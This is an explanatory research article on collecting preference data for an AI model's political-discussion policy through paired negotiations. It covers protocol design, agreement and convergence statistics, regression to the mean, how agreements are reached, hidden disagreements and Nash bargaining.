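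Users seem to find Sway's Guide fair. Heterodox Academy reports that 87% of more than 3,500 surveyed students agreed that it treated both sides with equal respect, while 3% disagreed. In a separate study, over 600 Americans of varied politics read real transcripts and saw no bias towards either side, though they noticed bias when researchers introduced it.

A guide that looks fair can still influence the positions people reach, for instance by questioning one person's assumptions more effectively or by mentioning one compromise first. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A guide is not instructed to persuade, so this is better evidence of what such models can do than of how a guide would behave. In the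 reflection experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the chatbot did not alter the direction or the total amount of opinion change. Still, the choice of the guide's model could matter if models differ in persuasiveness as much as they did in the survey experiments.

When people accept suggested rewordings, a model has written part of the preference data, and another model trained on it would learn from that text as if people had written it. In the running example, a guide that treats both sides equally and never gives a verdict also behaves much like position 3, so Ruth and Daniel would spend 20 minutes watching a demonstration of one of the options they are supposed to judge.

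*Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills* (Carlson, 2026) ranks the possible roles for an AI from lowest to highest risk as coach, mediator and conversation partner. For policy negotiation, fixed on-screen prompts could do much of a mediator's work without any model. An organiser who does want a guide can test whether it biases the results by randomly assigning pairs to no guide or to guides built on different models, then comparing the joint positions they reach.

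### A protocol for Ruth and Daniel

For the five-step scale, the following would be a sensible starting point. The timings are estimates for a pilot to correct.

1. **Reading, 4 minutes.** Each person reads the five positions with a sample answer for each, and consents to the use of the marks and the transcript in training a model.
2. **First marks, 3 minutes.** Each marks a private position. The screen then states the default, that the assistant declines to discuss rent caps, and asks for an acceptance range and a sentence or two of reasons.
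3. **Matching, 2 minutes.** The organiser pairs people at least two steps apart, so that at least one option lies between them. Each sees the other's position, reasons and pseudonym, but no party.
4. **Understanding, 8 minutes.** They chat in text. Each explains a position, and the other restates it until the first person accepts the summary.
5. **Settling, 12 minutes.** A fixed prompt asks them to consider every option from one mark to the other, starting from the lower mark in half the pairs and the higher mark in the rest. A joint position counts only if both select it. After five minutes, either may choose "no agreement", and the pair can use any remaining time to write down what kept them apart.
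6. **Second marks, 3 minutes.** They separate and again give a private position, an acceptance range and reasons. Pay is the same whatever they answer.
7. **Follow-up.** A month later, each marks the scale once more.

Most pairs would negotiate without an AI guide, and a randomly chosen minority would have one for comparison. The session takes 32 minutes without the follow-up. At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues paid each participant, a pair would cost about $21.

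## Measuring movement and agreement

The organiser has five numbers from Ruth and Daniel's session. Ruth and Daniel marked 2 and 5 before talking, declared 3 as their joint position, and marked 3 and 4 afterwards. Different measures use different parts of that record and can give different results for how well the conversation went.

### One pair

Call Ruth's first and second marks $a_0$ and $a_1$, Daniel's $b_0$ and $b_1$, and their joint position $j$.

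| Measure | Formula | Ruth and Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | yes or no | yes, at 3 |
| Remaining distance | $\lvert a_1-b_1\rvert$ | 1 |
| Convergence | $1-\lvert a_1-b_1\rvert/\lvert a_0-b_0\rvert$ | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Concession | $\lvert j-a_0\rvert$ and $\lvert j-b_0\rvert$ | Ruth 1, Daniel 2 |
| Joint–private gap | $\lvert a_1-j\rvert$ and $\lvert b_1-j\rvert$ | Ruth 0, Daniel 1 |

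*Convergence* is the share of the initial distance that is gone after the conversation. It is 1 if the two people end on the same mark, 0 if the distance hasn't changed, and negative if they move apart. If Ruth had gone to 1 and Daniel had stayed at 5, it would be −0.33. The same movement produces a higher convergence when a pair starts closer together. If one person moves one step towards the other, convergence is 0.5 for a pair that started two steps apart but 0.25 for a pair that started four apart, so it helps to report the remaining distance as well.

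Some studies report the narrowing in points instead. Li and colleagues, in their experiment on reflection before a discussion, measured the gap between the two most extreme opinions in each group of three. On a seven-point scale, the discussion narrowed the gap by 0.56 points in groups that had used the chatbot, 0.45 in groups that had reflected in writing and 0.37 in groups that had watched a video. By the same calculation, the gap between Ruth and Daniel narrowed by 2 points.

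A *concession* is the distance from a person's first mark to the joint position. Averaging concessions over many pairs can show whether people at one end of the scale give up more than people at the other, as might happen if the default outcome suits one end. The *joint–private gap* is the distance between the joint position and the position a person marks alone afterwards. Daniel's gap of 1 suggests that he accepted position 3 without coming to prefer it, though gaps can have other causes.

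Convergence can be measured even for pairs that fail to agree, although concessions and the gap cannot. If Ruth and Daniel had ended at 3 and 4 without agreeing, a count of agreements would have missed how far they had moved.

Ruth and Daniel ended closer together even if the steps between positions are unequal, because both final marks lie between their first marks. A pair that went from 1 and 3 to 4 and 5 would have ended closer together only if the step from 4 to 5 is smaller than the distance from 1 to 3.

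### The same convergence with opposite meanings

Suppose two other pairs also start at 2 and 5. One ends at 2 and 3, and the other at 4 and 5. Convergence is 0.67 for both, but the first pair now wants an assistant that doesn't judge the arguments, while the second wants one that does. Anyone using the data to train a model needs to know the direction of movement at least as much as the amount.

Convergence also doesn't show how two people came closer. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in deliberation, describes two group discussions that leave the same distribution of opinions. In one, everyone shifts towards the average by the same proportion, so the order of opinions doesn't change. This could be conformity or a statistical artefact. In the other, some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics, which suggests that people reconsidered. The same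 can happen in a pair. If the person who began at 2 ends at 4 and the person who began at 5 ends at 3, convergence is again 0.67, but they have moved past each other, which wouldn't happen if they had only met halfway. One such swap could be chance, so the organiser should count swaps across many pairs.

### Agreement across many pairs

When several people label the same texts, researchers usually measure their agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these coefficients, describes *weighted kappa*, which gives two raters partial credit for near misses, and *Krippendorff's alpha*, which handles any number of raters and several kinds of scale. Both compare the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. When they are applied to negotiation, each pair takes the place of a text, and the disagreement expected by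 chance is what would occur if the same people were paired at random.

Four pairs are enough to show the calculation:

| Pair | Marks before | Squared distance | Marks after | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Daniel | 2, 5 | 9 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| Second pair | 1, 4 | 9 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Third pair | 2, 4 | 4 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| Fourth pair | 1, 5 | 16 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 9.5 | | 1.5 |

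The formula for weighted kappa is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,k} w_{ck}\,p_{ck}}{\sum_{c,k} w_{ck}\,q_{ck}}$$

In this formula, $p_{ck}$ is the share of pairs in which one person marks *c* and the other marks *k*, $q_{ck}$ is the share that random pairing would give, and $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that disagreement. With quadratic weights, $w_{ck}=(c-k)^2$, so the numerator is the average squared distance in the table. Before the conversations, the eight marks are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Two marks drawn independently from that list have an average squared distance of 5, and the observed average is 9.5, so kappa is 1 − 9.5/5 = −0.9. After the conversations, the expected and observed averages are both 1.5, so kappa is 0.

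This calculation counts each pair in both orders, because neither partner is naturally the first rater. If the organiser always entered the lower mark first, kappa before the conversations would be exactly 0, because the formula would compare low marks only with high ones.

Alpha compares partners with all possible pairings of the same marks:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance within pairs}}{\text{average squared distance over all possible pairings}}$$

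Alpha counts both orders by design. Its ordinal version, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) sets out, also avoids assuming equal steps. It measures the distance between positions *c* and *k* by how many marks lie at and between them:

$$\delta_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of marks at position *g*. Before the conversations, six marks lie from position 2 to position 5, with two at each end, so Ruth and Daniel are 6 − 2 = 4 apart. The squared distances for the four pairs are 16, 16, 4 and 36, which average 18. The average over all possible pairings of the eight marks is 11.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 18/11.43, or about −0.58. The same steps give about 0.13 after the conversations.

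James interprets a negative kappa as systematic disagreement. In this sample, the organiser created that disagreement by matching only people who were at least two steps apart. Such partners differ more than random ones, so both coefficients start below zero. The four pairs cut their average distance from 3 steps to 1, but their final kappa is 0, which would normally suggest that the conversations had produced little or no agreement. Here it means that partners are now about as close as any two people in the sample, which has itself become less divided. The organiser should report the starting value next to the final one and compare the rise with that of similar pairs who did not talk.

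Kappa can also be misleading when agreement is nearly complete. If both people mark 3 in nine pairs out of ten, and the people in the tenth pair mark 3 and 4, kappa is −0.05, because when almost everyone marks 3, chance would produce almost no disagreement. James calls this the kappa paradox and recommends considering Gwet's coefficients, AC1 and its ordinal version AC2, which are more stable when one answer dominates.

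The conventional thresholds for alpha are 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. They suit trained coders who apply one set of instructions and whose disagreements are mostly errors. No one instructs Ruth and Daniel on what to want, so a low alpha between partners isn't a defect in the data.

### Movement without a conversation

Anyone's answer on a given day depends partly on chance, such as their mood or a hasty reading of the options. If an organiser picks people because their answers were extreme, some of those answers will have been extreme by chance, and those people's next answers will tend to be less extreme. This is called *regression to the mean*.

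Suppose 100 people have a settled view at position 5. They mark 5 on 80% of occasions and 4 on the rest. Another 200 have a settled view at position 4, which they mark 60% of the time, with 3 and 5 getting 20% each. If nobody else marks 5, then 120 people do so on the first occasion, 80 from the first group and 40 from the second. The organiser picks these 120 and asks them again later, with no conversation in between. This time 72 mark 5, 40 mark 4 and 8 mark 3, so their average drops from 5 to 4.53. If people picked for marking 1 show the mirror-image pattern, their average rises to 1.47. The average distance between partners then falls from 4 to 3.07, a convergence of 0.23, even though nobody has changed their mind.

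Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, deliberately produced a false effect of this kind. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. The researchers told them that the screen also held an invisible average of other students' ratings. A computer had set each average equal to the student's own rating or up to three points above or below it. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved towards the invisible averages. A face with a high first rating was likely to have a lower invisible average, because the scale left little room above, and its second rating tended to fall anyway. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings. Matched negotiation has the same structure, because anyone who marks 5 can only get a partner with a lower mark.

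The best remedy is a control group that answers the same questions twice without a conversation in between. In the protocol for Ruth and Daniel, the organiser would match everyone in the same way, then randomly choose some pairs to watch an unrelated video instead of talking. If the talking pairs converge by 0.60 and the others by 0.23, the conversation accounts for about 0.37. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, compared more than 500 American voters who met for a weekend of discussion with a control group that answered the same questions before and after. According to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, participants' views became less polarised on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals, at least in the short term.

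Another safeguard is to match people on one mark and measure movement from a fresh one. In the example, the 120 people would already average 4.53 on the fresh mark, so further movement would need another explanation. Li and colleagues did something similar. They formed groups using people's first answers and measured narrowing from their second answers, given after the reflection or the video. A gap of minutes may be too short, since people can remember their first answer and repeat it. Even so, answers in the video condition moved by an average of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale before any discussion.

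### Two people are not two independent results

After the conversation, Ruth's mark depends partly on what Daniel said. A hundred pairs therefore don't supply 200 independent answers. If partners' second marks have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of *N* people's marks is only as precise as an average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+\rho}$$

independent marks. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.6, that is 125. Ignoring the correlation would make the estimate of the average look more certain than it is.

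The simplest solution is to analyse one number per pair, such as convergence, because one partner's concession can determine the other's. If the first marks are 2 and 5 and the joint position lies between them, the two concessions must add up to 3. Ruth's concession of 1 means that Daniel's must be 2, so treating them as separate findings would count the same fact twice.

When researchers analyse individuals, they often include a *random intercept*, a baseline shared by everyone in the same group, as Li and colleagues did for their groups of three. An ordinary random intercept can only represent partners who are more alike than strangers. Partners matched for disagreement can be less alike than strangers, so analysing them requires a model that also allows a negative correlation between partners.

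A related method estimates how strongly discussion partners influence a person's opinion. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* describes, as current practice, an equation that predicts a person's later opinion from their own earlier opinion and the average earlier opinion of the others at the table. In a pair, that average is the partner's first mark. People who start at the same position need to meet partners at different positions, because if everyone at 2 met someone at 5, the method could not separate the partner's influence from regression to the mean. Drawing each partner at random from everyone at least two steps away would help.

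### Pairs that quit

Suppose 100 pairs start and 70 finish with an average convergence of 0.67. If the other 30 quit because they were getting nowhere, their convergence may be 0, which would make the average for all 100 pairs 0.47. If each of those 30 pairs had moved apart by a third of its initial distance, the average would be 0.37. The organiser should report the result for every matched pair under assumptions like these, and ask people who leave for one last private mark. The agreement rate also depends on which pairs are counted, since 60 agreements would be 60% of the pairs that started and 86% of those that finished.

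Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, of whom 1,173 were in groups where everyone finished. The losses didn't differ detectably between the three conditions, which is some reassurance that the conditions can be compared. Even so, different kinds of people may have left each condition, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

Quality checks can also remove failed negotiations from a dataset. For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023) collected online chats in which small groups solved a logic puzzle. They kept 482 conversations and dropped 160 that were too short, were poor in quality or had too few active participants. This is sensible for a puzzle, but in a policy negotiation, a short exchange may come from two people who saw at once that they would never agree. Dropping it would make the topic look easier to settle than it is.

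### Measures taken from the transcript

Private marks show people's final positions, and a transcript may show how they reached them. Some features of a transcript can be measured just by counting, such as how evenly people took part, which Karadzhov and colleagues measured with *entropy*. For two people, entropy is 1 when each contributes half and falls towards 0 as one person's share approaches 100%. If Ruth writes 60% of the messages, it is 0.97, and if she writes 90%, it is 0.47. About 40% of the study's two-person conversations were almost perfectly balanced, whereas in larger groups one member often drove the discussion.

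Judging the quality of an argument is harder. The standard instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, a set of rating scales for single contributions that Li and colleagues also used. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis, had two trained people and four language models score 200 contributions to debates in the British House of Commons:

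| What the coders scored | Two people, AC1 | Two people, weighted kappa | Models and lead coder, AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Liu planned to rely on kappa but switched to AC1 because most contributions received the same middle score. There is a good case for the switch, but AC1 is high for respect mainly because coders kept choosing the neutral score, so it is weak evidence that they could spot the rare insult. On counterarguments, the two coders used different standards, since one gave the top score to 48% of contributions and the other to 1%. A model that matches a human coder on that item is therefore matching an unreliable measure.

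Li and colleagues compared their model's scores with human scores on 108 chat messages, each scored by three people. On messages that both the model and the people rated as relevant, their total scores had a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.74 for level of justification, 0.63 for attempts to build consensus, 0.49 for treatment of counterarguments and 0.05 for respect towards groups. When the model scored everything again, its group averages had a correlation of about 0.95 with the earlier ones, so consistency between runs is weak evidence that people would agree with the scores. The scores seem good enough for comparing average quality across many conversations, but too rough for deciding whether one participant answered another's objection.

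Software can also estimate a person's position from the text. *Conditional Endorsement*, the study with simulated Canadian adults, had no second rating from its agents. The researchers trained a classifier on the written answers and ratings that agents gave alone, then applied it to each agent's first and last turns in a discussion. They used the results to label 1,533 pairs as converging, unchanged or more polarised. But replies in a conversation differ from answers given alone. The instructions also invited agents to build on each other's arguments, which could make an agent sound closer to its partner without changing its position.

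Results from *DeliData* suggest that a classifier can be much less accurate in a new setting. Its classifier sorted messages into broad types with 87% accuracy on the puzzle chats, but 71% on 110 messages from people judging whether content was fake. It did worst on proposed solutions, where a score combining missed cases and false alarms fell from 0.83 to 0.17. An organiser would want to find proposals such as "could you live with 3?" in a negotiation, and would therefore need to test any classifier on a new set of human-coded negotiations. Human coders for *DeliData* agreed fairly well on the main labels (kappa 0.75 and 0.71) and less well on finer ones (0.53).

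*A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) presents a way to compare whole conversations by how they unfold. A language model lists the patterns in one conversation in order, such as a hostile opening that gives way to a concession, and the method checks how well they line up with another conversation. On simulated test cases, the measure picked the more similar of two conversations 92% of the time when all were on the same topic. It could help an organiser find negotiations in which one person wore the other down. It doesn't measure what either person wants, so it can't replace the private marks.

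### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Did the pair settle on a policy? | Agreement reached | Count every pair that started |
| How far apart are they now? | Remaining distance | Assumes equal steps |
| How much of their disagreement is gone? | Convergence | Doesn't show direction; compare with pairs that didn't talk |
| Who gave up more to agree? | Concession | One partner's figure often determines the other's |
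| Does each person privately hold the agreed position? | Joint–private gap | Exists only for pairs that agreed |
| Are partners closer than random pairs from the sample? | Weighted kappa, with each pair in both orders | Starts below 0 in matched samples; misleading when nearly everyone marks the same option |
| The same, without assuming equal steps | Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha | Same as for kappa |
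| Did both people take part? | Entropy of messages or words | Says nothing about quality |
| Did they give reasons and answer objections? | Discourse quality scores | Reliability varies widely between items |
| When in the conversation did someone shift? | Stance classifier | Needs testing on human-coded negotiations |

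## What an agreement says about what people prefer

Ruth and Daniel started at 2 and 5 and declared 3. The organiser must decide whether that 3 deserves more weight than their first marks. The argument for giving it more weight has three premises: people's first answers are often uninformed or unstable; talking with an opponent brings out reasons, trade-offs and strength of feeling; and a position both people accept has a claim to weight that an average of their marks lacks.

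### How much a first answer is worth

In *People Don’t Know What They Want*, Shutaro Aoyama, writing as blu3mo, describes helping to collect 30,000 opinions on urban policy in Tokyo. Typical entries were "Lower taxes" and "School lunches should be better". He concluded that people often have a feeling about an issue without a position precise enough to negotiate with. At a citizens' assembly in the Japanese city of Ota, one woman said firmly that school lunches had got worse. The facilitator asked whether that was a fact or an impression, and after a pause she said it was an impression.

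One explanation, from Fishkin and colleagues, is that most people have little reason to study an issue because one opinion among millions hardly affects anything. In America in One Room, their 2019 weekend experiment, American voters read balanced briefings and discussed 47 proposals in groups of about 13. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. Opinions in the control group barely changed. Nobody asked the groups to agree, and people gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires, which reduced social pressure.

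Such large shifts suggest that many of the first answers were fragile, but the later answers may be fragile too. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same voters ten months later. The voters' policy views had moved much of the way back, and the remaining shift largely disappeared when they were compared with the control group. The researchers reply that later reversion doesn't undermine a consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a good defence when the consultation advises a government that decides once, but a weaker one when it guides an AI assistant that will talk to people for years, since most of those people will never have taken part in the deliberation.

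Which of Ruth's marks counts as her preference depends on how preference is defined. Konya and colleagues define a person's will as the final deliberate judgment that determines what the person voluntarily does. Ruth's mark after the conversation fits this definition better than a mark she made in her first three minutes. But if her mark is back at 2 a month later, it is unclear which judgment was final. Konya and colleagues considered counting only judgments that come out of collective deliberation, but left that restriction out of their definition.

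### What an opponent adds

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested whether hearing someone's reasons helps more than learning that they disagree. In the experiment, 316 paid online crowd workers labelled texts alone, discussed the disputed ones in writing with one or two others, and then labelled them again alone. One task was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and 25 of these sentences had a known correct answer. Workers who discussed those sentences became more accurate. Workers who saw only how others had voted (26 people) or simply looked again (24 people) did not detectably improve. These comparison groups were small, but the result suggests that the discussion itself helped. Some workers said that others had pointed out details they had missed.

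Discussion also helps people estimate numerical facts. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that the combined answers of a few five-person debating groups were more accurate than the average answer of a large crowd. But nobody can check Ruth's mark against a correct answer, so these results support the second premise only for the factual beliefs behind her mark, such as whether an assistant's answers could sway an election.

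People may not need an opponent to reveal their trade-offs. Aoyama and his cofounders spent most of a week arguing about the design of a dashboard, then each spent ten minutes alone answering questions on a phone. Their answers showed that they agreed on almost everything except whether to put clarity or efficiency first when the two conflict. An organiser could get much of this benefit from a good questionnaire, at a fraction of the cost. An opponent makes a narrower contribution. Daniel raises objections that Ruth would not have raised against herself, and she has to decide whether she would actually give up position 2.

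A conversation can also create the view it seems to uncover. An early version of Aoyama's tool drafted proposals for users, who loved it, but he came to think it was replacing their framing with the system's, a danger he called "ventriloquism with good UX". A fluent partner could likewise replace Ruth's framing with their own. Aoyama's remedy is to make people write the final position themselves. Asking Ruth after the conversation to give her reasons in her own words serves the same purpose, and the organiser can check whether her reasons merely repeat Daniel's messages.

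### What acceptance adds to an average

A joint position requires both people's consent, whereas anyone can average their separate marks without asking them. That consent may matter to people who have to live with a rule they would not have chosen. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that whether the losing side sees a decision as legitimate depends more on how fair the procedure seemed than on the outcome. This finding supports any procedure that people consider fair, whether negotiation or an ordinary vote.

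Acceptance also depends on the default. If Daniel says "yes" to position 2 only because he doesn't want the assistant to decline, his answer is stronger evidence of his view of the default than of his view of position 2. Researchers can detect this problem by varying the default between pairs, but they can't remove it that way.

A weaker version of the third premise still holds. Ruth and Daniel's agreement is evidence that, given this default, someone who wanted 2 and someone who wanted 5 can both tolerate 3. Their average of 3.5 doesn't show what both can tolerate. If many pairs reach similar agreements, developers learn which policies people on both sides can tolerate.

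### Four routes to position 3

How much the agreement reveals about the pair's preferences depends on how they reached it. The table shows the pattern that each way of reaching agreement would produce on its own.

| Route | Private marks straight after | Private marks a month later | Answers about a concrete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3, unless the effect fades | Same |
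| Compromise | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | Same |
| Conformity | 3 and 3, or 2 and 5 if people feel free to differ | 2 and 5 | Same |
| Misunderstanding | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | Different |

**Persuasion.** Daniel had thought only about what he wanted as a user, but he comes to share Ruth's worry about elections. He convinces her that bare facts don't help a user see why anybody disagrees. Both now prefer position 3, so their first marks are out of date. The organiser should look for matching private marks and for reasons that neither person gave at the start. The organiser can also ask about an issue they did not discuss, such as immigration. If the point about elections persuaded Daniel, his answer should change there too.

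America in One Room suggests that groups can move this way. On refugees, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' view, while the share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer refugees rose from 58% to 75%. If people had been splitting the difference, Democrats would have moved towards the Republicans' view.

In a compromise, neither person changes their mind, so their ideal positions are still 2 and 5. But position 3 lies in both acceptance ranges, and both prefer it to an assistant that declines. The gap between the joint position and their private ideals, together with the acceptance ranges, shows that they compromised. Position 3 is then useful evidence of what they can tolerate, but it isn't either person's ideal.

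**Conformity.** Daniel writes long, confident messages, and Ruth agrees to 3 because she doesn't want to seem unreasonable. Her agreement reflects the situation more than her preferences. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* describes research in which people adjust their moral views to match what they think the majority believes.

This route is the hardest to identify, because Ruth may repeat the 3 in private to look consistent. If she returns to 2 a month later, that doesn't show she was only conforming, since people persuaded by an argument can drift back too. A better test would be an experiment in which the organiser tells a random half of participants that their partner will see their second mark, and promises the others that the partner won't. If more people in the first group repeat the joint position, the difference measures conformity.

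The organiser could also show some participants only their partner's mark and how sure the partner is, so that any movement happens without an argument from the partner. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a similar design. Participants judge a moral dilemma and rate their confidence, then judge it again after seeing signals of how divided and how certain other people were. The study counts a view as weakened if the verdict stays the same but confidence drops, which Ruth and Daniel's marks alone would not show. Such comparisons can estimate how common conformity is across many pairs, but they can't establish why Ruth in particular agreed.

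An agreement can rest on a misunderstanding. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both sincerely accept "give each side's arguments". Ruth expects the two sides to get equal space, while Daniel expects the assistant to include the best reply to each argument, so that weak arguments look weak. They have accepted the same sentence but expect different policies, and their private marks will match as long as neither notices. To find out, the organiser has to ask them separately about a concrete case, such as whether the assistant should include a rebuttal when only one side has a good one.

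### Hidden disagreements

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this last route in *Illusion of Alignment*. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of the software and the engineer prepares for its modern successor, but nothing in their conversation looks like a disagreement.

A language model invented pairs of colleagues whose private goals and assumptions conflicted, then wrote work conversations in which neither person openly debated the conflict. The test set for detection had 300 of these dialogues. A second model, the detector, saw only the transcript and each person's public role, and wrote multiple-choice questions. A third model answered the questions separately as each person. Where the two answers differed, the detector had found a possible hidden disagreement.

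The researchers scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements found. The best of nine existing models, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5%, but only 32.2% when asked just to list the disagreements. A small model trained for the task scored 51.8%, which is not a clear improvement. When GPT-5.4 could also see each person's private thoughts and assumptions, its score rose to 84.4%. The main obstacle therefore seems to be information missing from the transcript, which newer models would also lack. Clearer wording would only partly help, since 24% of the planted disagreements were about the meaning of a term.

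The researchers then tried the detectors on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. The trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced. Of the questions that participants answered differently, they accepted 94.5% as signs of a real disagreement. However, these results may not apply to strangers discussing politics, because the participants were colleagues planning work. A question can also create a difference between two people who had never thought about the point, a risk that participants' confirmation reduces but does not remove.

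Reading Ruth and Daniel's transcript therefore isn't enough. The organiser should also have them separately answer a few questions about concrete cases. When answers differ, Liu and colleagues recommend more discussion, which would let the pair see the difference and decide whether they still agree. That would lengthen the session, but an agreement on position 3 is poor training data if Ruth and Daniel mean different things by it.

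### Quick agreement on moral questions

People with opposite moral views can reach agreement quickly. In *How can groups make good decisions*, Sigman and Ariely describe an exercise in which a conference audience judged moral dilemmas, including whether it was acceptable to ignore an AI's feelings and shut it down. Groups of three then had two minutes to reach a consensus. Many did, even when their members had started with opposite views.

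*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) reports two large experiments of this kind. Groups that reached consensus often contained people with extreme views and low confidence, plus one person who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates, or "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's judgment, apparently by acting as mediators. Ruth and Daniel have no third person between them, so the result may not carry over to pairs. It is still a reason to ask each person how confident they are when they make their first mark, since two unsure people at 2 and 5 may settle much more easily than two who are certain.

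*Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020) comes closer to the two-person format. Pairs talked briefly face to face and tried to agree on how right or wrong an issue was. They agreed more often than a separate group predicted when imagining the same conversations. Neither this result nor the speed of the conference exercise shows whether people changed their minds. Two minutes is very little time to revise a moral conviction, so some of those agreements were probably compromises or conformity.

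### When a pair fails to agree

An organiser who discards failed negotiations loses information about both bargaining problems and real conflicts. If Ruth's and Daniel's acceptance ranges both include position 3 and they still fail to agree, the problem lies in the bargaining, perhaps because each held out for more. If the ranges don't overlap, the two have a real conflict under that default.

Schaekermann and colleagues let workers label a case "irresolvable". They counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group separately chose the same label other than "irresolvable". Groups resolved fewer cases when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. With other factors held constant, the odds of resolving a case were about 88% lower if everyone in the group called it subjective than if nobody did. But workers named the causes after the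 discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. Pairs had about twice the odds of resolving a case as groups of three, though these pairs existed only because a third member had dropped out.

Long deliberation can deepen disagreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes 15 New Zealanders who spent four days hearing experts and discussing whether to change the law. They ended up firmer in their views and more polarised, and the researchers concluded that no position would be acceptable to all sides. The group was small, but requiring it to produce a joint statement would have hidden this disagreement.

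Schaekermann and colleagues cite Solomon, who argues that dissenters often hold evidence or insights that a group loses when it pushes for agreement. The pressure can be mild, such as a remark from a facilitator. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* analysed 242 facilitator remarks about compromise or consensus and found that 61.6% encouraged it and 38.4% discouraged it. Two groups discussing the same issue could therefore face different amounts of pressure, depending on their facilitator.

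Another criticism is that consensus favours the more fluent speaker. In the crowd-worker study, groups were more likely to settle a case when some members wrote much more than others. But these groups were also more likely to settle on the correct label, perhaps because the person who wrote more was often better informed. That doesn't justify favouring the person who writes more when the question is what an assistant ought to do, because writing more doesn't entitle Daniel's preferences to more weight than Ruth's.

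*Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* describes how defenders of consensus argue for it. People have to cooperate, so they need ways to bring their beliefs and plans into line, and exchanging reasons is a promising one. An assistant likewise has to respond somehow when a user asks about rent caps, and even declining is a policy. If the people who disagree don't work out a response, somebody else will choose one for them. Defenders can also point to jury research, cited by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which requiring unanimity produced more conflict, more changes of position and greater confidence in the verdict. However, people may feel surer simply because everyone around them agrees.

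Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that people working on subjective questions should argue firmly for their own reading and change it only for a good reason, such as having a false assumption pointed out. This advice works for the private marks but would rule out most compromises, because neither Ruth nor Daniel has made a mistake. It makes more sense to let them settle on a policy that neither thinks is best, as long as their private marks are kept alongside it and they aren't penalized for ending with "no agreement".

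## From many pairs to one collective position

An assistant needs one rule for contested political questions, so the organiser still has to combine the pairs' joint positions. Theorists have studied two main ways to do this. In the first, each pair hands its agreement to the next pair as a new default. In the second, many pairs choose between the same two options and the organiser counts their choices. Both approaches start from a prediction of what two people will agree on.

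### Where two people settle

The mathematician John Nash published the standard prediction in 1950. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the default outcome. On a policy scale, a person's gain is the number of steps by which an option is closer to their ideal position than the default is. If the ideal positions are *u* and *v* and the default is *a*, the pair picks the option *o* that maximises

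$$(|u-a|-|u-o|)\times(|v-a|-|v-o|)$$

Neither gain can be negative, because anyone who would lose from an agreement can refuse it. With Ruth's ideal position at 2, Daniel's at 5 and a default of 1, the calculation is short:

| Option | Ruth's gain | Daniel's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | Ruth refuses |
| 5 | −2 | 4 | Ruth refuses |

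They settle on 2, Ruth's ideal position, and not near the midpoint of 3.5. Whenever both ideal positions lie on the same side of the default, the pair settles on the one nearer the default, so the person with less to lose from the default gets their ideal position. Suppose the nearer one is *g* steps from the default. Both people gain *g* there. If they go *x* steps further towards the other person's ideal, one gains *g* − *x* and the other *g* + *x*, and the product of their gains drops to *g*² − *x*². If they stop *x* steps short, both gain only *g* − *x*.

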